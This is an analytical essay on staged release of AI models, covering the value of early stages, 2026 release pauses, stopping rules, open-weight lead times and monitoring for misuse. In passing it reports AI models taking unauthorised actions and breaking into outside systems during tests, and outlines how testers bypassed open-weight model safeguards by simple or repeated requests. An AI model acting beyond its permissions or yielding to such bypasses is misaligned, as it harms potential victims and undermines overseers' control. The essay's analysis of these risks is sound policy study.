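Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its general release because the US government ordered it to. A staged release should let a developer find problems earlier and stop by its own choice. One objection is that a company may have decided on general release before the first stage begins, since it has already paid for the training and may have promised the product to customers and investors. In that case, the early stage lets the company say it was careful, but no finding would lead it to stop.

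### What an early stage is worth

An early stage improves a decision only if some finding would change it. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case releasing it causes a loss of 100. Otherwise releasing it brings a gain of 20. Holding it back is worth 0. A developer that releases without learning anything more can expect:

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

Now suppose an early stage reveals for certain whether the system is harmful. The developer releases it if it is safe and holds it back if it is not, so the expected result is:

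0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18

The stage is therefore worth 10. If the developer would release the system whatever the stage revealed, the expected result is 8 again and the stage is worth nothing, or less than nothing if it costs money or early users hurt anyone.

In practice, stages miss some harmful systems, and developers sometimes ignore what a stage finds. If a stage exposes a harmful system half the time and the developer acts on the finding half the time, the stage stops only a quarter of harmful systems, and its value falls from 10 to 2.5.

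A developer can justify stopping without proof of harm. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice once the chance of harm exceeds one in six, or about 17%. A warning sign twice as common in harmful systems as in safe ones would raise the chance from 10% to about 18%, which is enough.

These gains and losses include everyone's. The company's own may differ, because the victims of a fraud bear most of the losses. If the company expected to profit even from a harmful release, no finding would change its decision unless a court or regulator intervened or the company held back on moral grounds.

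### What would count as stopping

A staged release counts as stopped if the developer pauses it and later resumes, halts it with no end date, or reverses it permanently. The developer must also have done so because of what early users did with the system and the harm that resulted. Stopping because of earlier tests, a rival's launch, high running costs or a government order may be sensible, but it doesn't count, because the developer didn't learn the reason from the early stage.

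The table sorts the main releases described so far by outcome, and adds two cases that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026.

| Release | Outcome | Main cause | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Completed | No strong evidence of misuse | OpenAI |
| GPT-3, from 2020 | Completed | More confidence in detecting misuse | OpenAI |
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Completed | Better safeguards, partly from early use | OpenAI |
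| Sora, 2024 | Preview cut short, general release 13 days later | Protest by testers, who leaked access | OpenAI |
| Sora 2, 2025 | Pause for videos of Martin Luther King Jr. only | Users' videos and a request from King's estate | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Pause in staff access, later restored | The model's behaviour in staff use | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Suspension for 19 days | A bypass that Amazon researchers found | US government |
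| Voice Engine, from 2023 | Years with a few partners, then approved customers | Dangers known before the trial | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Restriction to approved customers | Government request | OpenAI and the US government |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No general release | Hacking ability found in tests | Anthropic |
| Another OpenAI model, September 2026 | Halt in the roll-out | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI |
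| Anthropic model used by staff, 2026 | Delay in full internal use | Unfinished testing and monitoring | Anthropic |
| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Pause in general release, no end date | Misuse classifiers below standard | Anthropic |
| Sora app, 2026 | Permanent closure | Scarce computing power and a narrower focus | OpenAI |

Only two of these clearly meet the definition, and neither closely matches the case that supporters of staged release have in mind. OpenAI paused its long-running model because of the model's own behaviour, when only staff were using it. In response to misuse during Sora 2's invitation stage, OpenAI blocked videos of one man but kept the app open. Misuse by early users did not permanently end any release in the table.

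Microsoft permanently shut down its chatbot Tay after people misused it, but anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay from the first day. ElevenLabs and xAI added restrictions after people misused products that were open to the public. Companies can therefore change course when misuse is visible and embarrassing, but it is harder to find one that did so because of something only a small group of early users had revealed.

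The shortage of clear cases is only weak evidence that developers ignore what they find. Suppose again that 10% of systems are harmful and that an early stage exposes half of those. Even if every developer stopped a release when it exposed harm, only 5% of releases would stop, and there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no stops in ten releases.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

The pause in general release is the hardest case in the table to classify. Anthropic's chief executive disclosed it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay about slowing AI development. He wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause delayed some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson,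 2026) quotes him describing the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

The word "recently" means the pause began before the public heard of it. It probably began after 9 November, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that day. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that those models stayed available, as did Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic apparently considered its classifiers good enough for the models it was already selling.

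Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This resembles the staff stage at OpenAI, except that Amodei did not describe any incident that led to the delay.

Most of the coverage was about a separate measure, a delay in training. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks. That figure applies to training, although Johnson reported it as a delay to a public release. The pause in general release has no fixed length.

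Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision to delay training, but his statement didn't cover the pause in general release. Misuse by customers may therefore have contributed to that pause.

Anthropic could have discovered the weakness in its classifiers through its public models. People attack the filters on those models all the time, and some may have succeeded often enough to make the company doubt that similar filters would be enough for a stronger model. That would be iterative deployment rather than staged release. Or red teams may have beaten the classifiers planned for the new models. This seems more likely, since Anthropic left its existing models alone and judged the classifiers by what more capable models require. But it is unclear from the passage who found the problem or how. Either way, the pause did not result from early use of the new models,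 unless some trusted customers already had them.

### The reaction to the announcement

Amodei described the pause and the limits on internal use as costly. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, noted in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the shares had begun trading earlier that month and had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

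The rise doesn't prove that the pause cost little or that investors liked it. The essay contained several other announcements, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. Investors may also have cared more about the models already on sale than about launches with no announced date.

Critics of the essay focused mostly on its other measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridiculed a third promise, to wait 14 days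 before using a new model to improve later ones. These criticisms don't apply to the pause in general release, because preventing misuse would make it valuable even if research continued at full speed.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it is forced to act for reasons that are not obvious. That applies here, because the company was under several kinds of pressure that November. The government could still restore the export controls on Fable. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters. An outsider can't tell how much either of these mattered compared with the state of the classifiers.

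### Repairs and unseen halts

Supporters of staged release can reply that developers can act on evidence without stopping a release. OpenAI went ahead with DALL·E 2 but began rejecting uploads of realistic faces during the release. In the earlier example, if the developer can repair any harmful system fully and at no cost, every release brings a gain of 20. The stage is then worth 12, more than the 10 it was worth when the developer could only stop. If the repair removes half the harm and the developer releases the system anyway, the stage is worth 5. The reply is therefore sound as long as the repairs work, which the developer has to check after making them.

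Companies can also loosen safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic still barred work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic was acting on evidence, and false alarms do waste honest people's time, but a company determined to release a product also has good reason to fix a fault that annoys its customers. Repairs that delay a product or make it less attractive are better evidence that the company takes misuse seriously.

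Another reply is that developers may stop more often than the public realises. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company revealed the pause at the start of September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed. Anthropic paused training rather than a release, but a company that can keep a training pause quiet for weeks can presumably do the same when it stops a release.

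How easily a developer can halt a release in secret depends on who has the system. Staff and business partners may have signed confidentiality agreements, so a halt at that stage could remain secret indefinitely. If several hundred artists lose access to a video tool, they will notice and probably complain. The lack of known halts is therefore more informative for public previews than for testing inside companies.

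Publicising a halt can make a company look responsible, but it can also reveal a weakness to attackers, rivals and regulators. There could be many secret halts or none, so they can't count in favour of staged release until someone discloses them.

### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A developer could answer the original objection more directly by stating publicly, before the first stage, which findings would prevent the next one. Medical researchers do something similar in large drug trials, where they usually write the stopping rules into the plan before the first patient joins. They also appoint an independent board of doctors and statisticians, who can see which patients are receiving the drug and how they are doing, while the people running the trial cannot. At agreed times, the board recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. Merck used such rules when it tested RotaTeq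 for the side effect that had ended sales of RotaShield.

If researchers set the limit in advance, nobody can quietly move it after seeing the results. Researchers can also allow for the number of times the board will look at the data. If a board accepts the usual 5% chance of a false alarm at each of five looks, the chance of at least one false alarm over the whole trial is about 14%. Boards therefore often require much stronger evidence at the early looks than at the last.

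A developer might apply a similar rule to an AI system. Suppose the developer would accept 1 detected fraudster per 10,000 users but not 5. It admits 10,000 people and promises to pause if it confirms three or more cases.

| Cases that trigger a pause | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 1 per 10,000 | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 5 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 73% |

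A developer that stops a release after three cases of misuse will stop more dangerous systems than one that waits for a fourth, but it will also interrupt more acceptable ones. Either limit could be reasonable, but a developer that finds three cases before choosing a limit can then set it at four and continue the release.

AI developers would have more difficulty with such rules than drug companies do. A count covers only the kinds of misuse someone thought to count, and an early stage may reveal others. An independent board could deal with this if it were allowed to recommend stopping for reasons outside the rules. Opponents could also fake misuse to trigger a published limit. Severity matters as well as number, since one usable plan for a biological weapon is worse than a thousand spam messages.

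Lifland supports giving the government power to block releases, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of assessing AI risk is still immature. That is a good reason not to rely on numbers alone, and also a reason to have someone other than the developer make the judgement.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that reaches High until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also required safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's announcement of that version, an internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether to deploy. The group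 only gives advice, as a clinical trial's monitoring board does, but its members, unlike the board's, work for the company whose product they are judging.

These conditions can block a release, but they don't specify what finding would stop a developer between one stage and the next. *Sufficiently* could mean almost any level of risk. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticized the framework as very unclear about how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. It also described misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse would probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse. That helps only if the developer responds in time. OpenAI also left itself an exception that would let it consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

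In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August, it was preparing another version and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI paused the run after a model got into outside systems during internal tests.

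Anthropic's earlier policy set out the safeguards it would need at each level of capability, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3 moved away from such commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the new version's lead authors accepted significant responsibility for the change and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was giving up hard barriers to release and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought it was better to drop the commitments openly than to break them silently.

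Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is built around a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. According to Anthropic, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review since April, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. This gives the policy a little of the independence of a trial's monitoring board, but the reviewers examine a report the company has written, while a monitoring board sees the cases as they come in.

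Anthropic has since gone further by giving outside evaluators, including the nonprofits METR and SecureBio, roughly the same access as its employees. These evaluators could follow an early release closely. When Amodei proposed the idea in September, he compared the evaluators to bank regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

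Anthropic held back new models in November, months after dropping its firmest promise to do so. A company can evidently stop a release without a binding rule. But the public learned that there was a standard for the classifiers only after the classifiers had failed to meet it. Unless Anthropic publishes that standard before it resumes general release, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered the standard.

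## What is a cautious rollout worth when rivals release the same capability?

Anthropic's pause in November 2026 can keep its own new models away from criminals, but it can't stop another company from offering the same capabilities. The value of a cautious release is therefore limited by its lead time, the interval before others offer the same capability without the restriction.

Before a rival releases the same capability, the developer has to recruit users, observe how some of them misuse the system, and build safeguards against that misuse. Suppose it needs 3 weeks to recruit, 8 weeks to see enough misuse to recognise a pattern, and 5 weeks to build and test a filter, for a total of 16 weeks. If a rival releases an equivalent system without restrictions in week 20, the filter will have been working for four weeks before criminals can switch to the rival's system. If the rival releases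 its system in week 12, the developer knows what the misuse looks like but won't have a filter for another four weeks, and by then the criminals may have switched.

A filter still has some value after that, because not everyone switches. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the developer's system and the filter stops 800 of them. If nine in ten of those switch to the rival's system, the filter has kept 80 people from misusing either one. More would give up if the rival's system were worse, more expensive or harder to run.

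A short lead time also limits how many users a developer can observe. If it admits 1,000 people a week, it has 20,000 after 20 weeks. If 1 user in 10,000 attempts a certain kind of misuse and monitoring catches half of them, the developer has only a 63% chance of detecting at least one case in that time. The developer could admit people faster, but then more of them could do harm before the safeguards are ready.

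### DALL·E 2 and LLaMA

OpenAI began its preview of DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022. Midjourney opened to the public about 14 weeks later, and Stability AI officially published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, just under 20 weeks after the preview began. OpenAI's lead was shorter than the roughly six months it had with GPT-2, but it was long enough for the company to strengthen its safeguards.

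From 22 August, however, anyone who wanted a fake picture of a real person could run Stable Diffusion at home and switch off its built-in filter. OpenAI kept its waiting list for another five weeks, until 28 September. During that time, the list probably inconvenienced honest users more than people determined to misuse the technology. Outsiders can't tell how much the competition contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop the list.

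Meta lost control over who could use its language model LLaMA within a week, because of a leak rather than a rival's release. On 24 February 2023 it announced the model and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, The Verge reported. By the middle of the month, volunteers had the smallest version running on laptops, and a Stanford team had turned it into a chatbot for less than $600. Meta continued to review applications, but anyone it turned down could find a copy elsewhere.

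Meta restricted who could get LLaMA, but each approved researcher received a complete copy. When testers leaked access to Sora in 2024, OpenAI could cut everyone off within hours because the model was still on its own servers.

### How far open-weight models trail

Lead time now depends heavily on companies that train their own models and publish the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long these companies take to catch up. For each major open-weight model, it measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a combined index of tests to when the open model's weights were released.

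Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. Several earlier flagship models started two to six months behind, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release in December.

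Other estimates are mostly longer. The gap on Epoch AI's index of general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best one it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reached the same conclusion.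 In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

These gaps can be shorter than the lead times, because Raschka counted from the day a closed model became public. A model that first spent two months with a restricted group would have a lead time about two months longer than the gap. Even so, the 16-week programme in the example would have little time to spare, and in some cases would finish too late.

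### The lead of Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview quickly, releasing GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests.

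Those releases didn't end Anthropic's lead time, because OpenAI also limited exploit writing to vetted users. But from late April, Anthropic no longer had sole control over who would have such a model.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to ending the lead. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 83% for Mythos Preview. On 14 August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, while selected security partners used it in controlled conditions. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights came out about 20 weeks after Glasswing began, a lead similar to OpenAI's with DALL·E 2.

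GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. But when the security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, it completed only 3 at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leaders. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which, counting back from August, predate Mythos Preview. The CyberGym score can't settle the question, because that test is a poor measure of how well a model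 writes exploits. Anthropic's real lead may therefore have been longer than 20 weeks.

Defenders used the time to find and repair flaws, but publishing a repair can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws being fixed and built an attack that could read the files of anyone who opened a certain web page. The attack worked against six recent versions of Firefox. A head start in finding flaws is therefore worth much less if updates take weeks to reach users.

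The value of the lead also depends on how much harm an unrestricted Mythos would have done in April. In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine, since little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. After a flood of critical flaws was disclosed in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. The quiet weeks after August could mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the head start had worked, because Glasswing's partners had by then been repairing software for months.

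### What a developer loses with the weights

Z.ai could watch its partners use GLM-5.3 during the two weeks before it published the weights. After that, it could no longer monitor use or withdraw the model, so it may learn of misuse only from police or news reports.

Safeguards don't work well either. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added filters, monitoring and trained refusals, but that critics say these are harder to enforce once a model has been downloaded. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques. AISI had even less trouble with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when the testers repeated the request a few times.

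Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run, which matters for attacks that succeed only once in many attempts. AISI put the cost of one long simulated network attack at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, although each would be less likely to succeed.

A company can keep a model on its own servers before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did for 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But attackers can wait for the download, just as they can wait for a general release.

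### Preparing for an open release

A developer can't adjust an open-weight model after release, so it has to estimate beforehand what people could turn the model into. OpenAI attempted this before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, after postponing the release in July to allow more safety tests.

OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology. These results contributed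 to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

This kind of worst-case test is more informative than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests, because an attacker can train the refusals away. But the test only measures what OpenAI's team could achieve with 2025 methods, while attackers can keep trying better ones for as long as copies of the model exist. It also can't show how many people will use the model for ordinary fraud.

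Moonshot tried to remove the dangerous skill itself. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security tasks in a later phase, and removed both but kept general programming. It then had the model try to write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with up to three attempts at each.

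| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test. Cutting the model's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so general programming skill seems to account for most of its hacking ability. Someone could also recover some of what Moonshot removed by training the released model on hacking material, and a worst-case test like OpenAI's would show how much.

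### The argument from rivals

Moonshot defended the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. It does not want open weights to exceed the hacking capabilities of the most capable models, and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. OpenAI had also compared gpt-oss with existing models, and Anthropic used similar reasoning when it showed that weaker models could match the Fable 5 bypass.

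The reasoning is sound when the other model really is available. Suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm if it were the only one of its kind. If people can already download an equally capable one, most potential misusers have what they need, and releasing this model might add only 10 units. Holding it back would then prevent little harm and deprive honest users of a useful tool.

This reasoning is much less sound when the rival's release is only a prediction. Suppose two developers are both holding back such a model, each convinced that the other is about to publish. Each estimates that its own release will add 10 units, so both go ahead. Their estimates add up to 20, but together they have caused 110. If either had known the other was willing to wait, it might have waited too.

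Even developers who compare their releases only with existing models can raise the danger gradually. If each of ten releases is 5% more dangerous than the one before, no single release adds much, but the last is 63% more dangerous than the original model. Moonshot's rule has this weakness because it permits more dangerous open models whenever closed ones improve.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

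Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the company was governed by competitive pressure rather than safety. The clause is better than he suggests in one respect, because a rumour about a rival's plans would not be enough to trigger it. But OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival means little when the rival has published weights, because almost any filter on a hosted model is stronger than safeguards that users can remove. The condition about overall risk is therefore the main constraint, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it.

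So far, GLM-5.3 has not led OpenAI to open up its strongest hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch on 17 August with a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills, and in November the company gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. This is a weak test of the clause, because GPT-6 Cyber appears to be well ahead of any open-weight model.

### Learning from a rival's release

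A cautious developer can also learn from how people use a less cautious company's system. When 4chan users cloned celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs' beta in January 2023, other voice companies could see how people would misuse such a tool. OpenAI announced its Voice Engine trial 14 months later. If a rival's users have already revealed the obvious kinds of misuse, a developer can build safeguards against that misuse before its own first stage and spend the lead time looking for other kinds.

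A rival's model is easier to study when its weights are open, because anyone can test it without permission. Fasano and colleagues took the attacks that had defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards and tried them on Claude models with safeguards, and none succeeded. The Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues also gave software makers a reason to deliver fixes faster, whichever model an attacker might use.

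Outsiders can't learn the rate of misuse from a rival's release. The visible cases come mostly from people who wanted attention or got caught, and a rival that hosts its model seldom shares its logs. Anthropic passed technical details to partners after the extortion campaign of 2025, and public reports on misuse can reveal a criminal's methods. But another developer can't learn from either how many of its own users will try the same thing, or whether they will persist against stronger filters.

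## What if the first serious misuse cannot be undone?

In a staged release, a developer accepts a little misuse to prevent more. Hamza Chaudhry told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. How serious this objection is depends on how the harm grows with the number of users.

Some harm grows roughly in proportion to use. If 1 in 10,000 users of a text generator sends spam, 100 million users would include 10,000 spammers. A first stage with 1% of those users would include about 100 spammers, who would do about 1% of the harm and give the developer plenty of examples to study. If the developer then built a filter that stopped half of the remaining spam, the first stage would have prevented about 50 times as much harm as it allowed.

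Other harm can come from one person, such as somebody who engineers a pathogen and releases it. Suppose one user in a million would succeed in doing this with the system's help. The chance of at least one attack is about 1% with 10,000 users and 63% with a million. If the developer can learn only from an attack itself, a smaller stage lowers the chance of learning anything by as much as it lowers the risk.

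An early stage without an attack is not very reassuring either. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the system would enable one such attacker per million users or none. After 10,000 users and no attack, the developer should still put the chance that the system is dangerous at almost 50%. After a million users and no attack, that chance falls to 27%, but releasing the system to that many users carried a 32% risk of an attack.

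Misuse can do permanent harm even when one person can't harm many people at once. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake can't make strangers delete their copies, but a developer that learns from her case can still protect many others. With hacking, the number of victims one person can reach varies. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 may have hit 17 organisations, while one person with an unknown flaw in widely used software might hit thousands before anyone could repair it.

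### Learning from failed attempts

Developers can learn about misuse before an attack succeeds, because most people who try to build a weapon will fail, and monitoring may catch some of them. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and monitoring catches one in ten. After 30 attempts, the developer can expect to have caught three, and the chance that somebody has already succeeded is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%.

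That is much better than learning from the attack itself, but a 3% risk is still high if the result could be a pandemic. The 3% figure also depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how many attempts it takes before the developer can expect to have caught three and, in the last row, to have recognised what they mean.

| Assumptions | Attempts by then | Chance that at least one has succeeded |
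|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 succeeds, monitoring catches 1 in 10 | 30 | 3% |
| Monitoring catches only 1 in 100 | 300 | 26% |
| Monitoring catches only 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 succeeds, monitoring catches 1 in 10 | 30 | 96% |
| As in the top row, but the developer needs 12 more weeks to recognise the pattern, with 10 attempts a week | 150 | 14% |

The number of users also matters if attempts are rare. If 1 user in 100,000 tries, it takes about 3 million users to produce 30 attempts. A first stage with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including even one attempt and a 1% chance of catching one. Most warnings would then come after general release, which is a good reason to keep monitoring a system but does little to justify the early stages.

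The table also assumes that monitoring is as likely to catch an expert as a novice. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 attempts come from novices with no chance of success, and 10 come from experts who each have a one in ten chance. On average, one attempt in 1,000 still succeeds. But if monitoring catches only novices, the developer can ban hundreds of them without reducing the danger.

On the other hand, a biological weapon takes a long time to make, which gives monitoring many chances to detect the attempt. If a project requires 50 suspicious requests and monitoring has a 10% chance of detecting each, only about 0.5% of projects will go undetected. An attacker can improve those odds by spreading the requests over several accounts and rival models, or by using open-weight models, whose use nobody monitors.

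In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This case shows that monitoring can produce warnings before a disaster, but not what share of such work Anthropic catches, which is the most important number in the table.

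Monitoring may detect misuse too late to prevent harm. Months can pass between a conversation with a model and an experiment in a laboratory, and a user whose account is banned still knows the answers the model gave. A developer therefore has to act on weak signs. Miles Brundage's objection to waiting for overwhelming evidence of danger is strongest here, because that evidence might be the attack itself.

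### The economics of keeping options open

Economists studied permanent decisions under uncertainty long before generative AI. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible development. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restated the argument as a choice over two periods.

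Suppose that damming a valley brings a gain of 10 now, and that its later effects are equally likely to be a gain of 50 or a loss of 40. Building now is worth 10 + 25 − 20 = 15 on average. Building later without learning more is worth only 5, so a planner who expects to learn nothing will build now. But if research will reveal the later effects in time, the planner can wait and build only if they are good, which is worth 25 on average. The *quasi-option value*, the value of keeping the choice open until the information arrives, is the difference of 20 between building later with the research and building later without it. It doesn't always justify waiting. If building now brought an immediate gain of 30 instead of 10, it would be worth 35, which is more than the 25 from waiting, so the planner should build now.

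*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Some industries that have adopted the technology will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology first in the few industries where it could do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows.

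In one example, they assumed a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that an industry cannot switch back. After 20 quiet years, the estimated chance of disaster would fall from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption would take about 40 years if the new technology improved by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improved by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when misused and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long-run benefits. Private firms would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

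These results depend on the assumption that society learns just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Supporters of staged release assume nearly the opposite. Acemoglu and Lensman defended their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they accepted that trying the technology in a few industries might teach more, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

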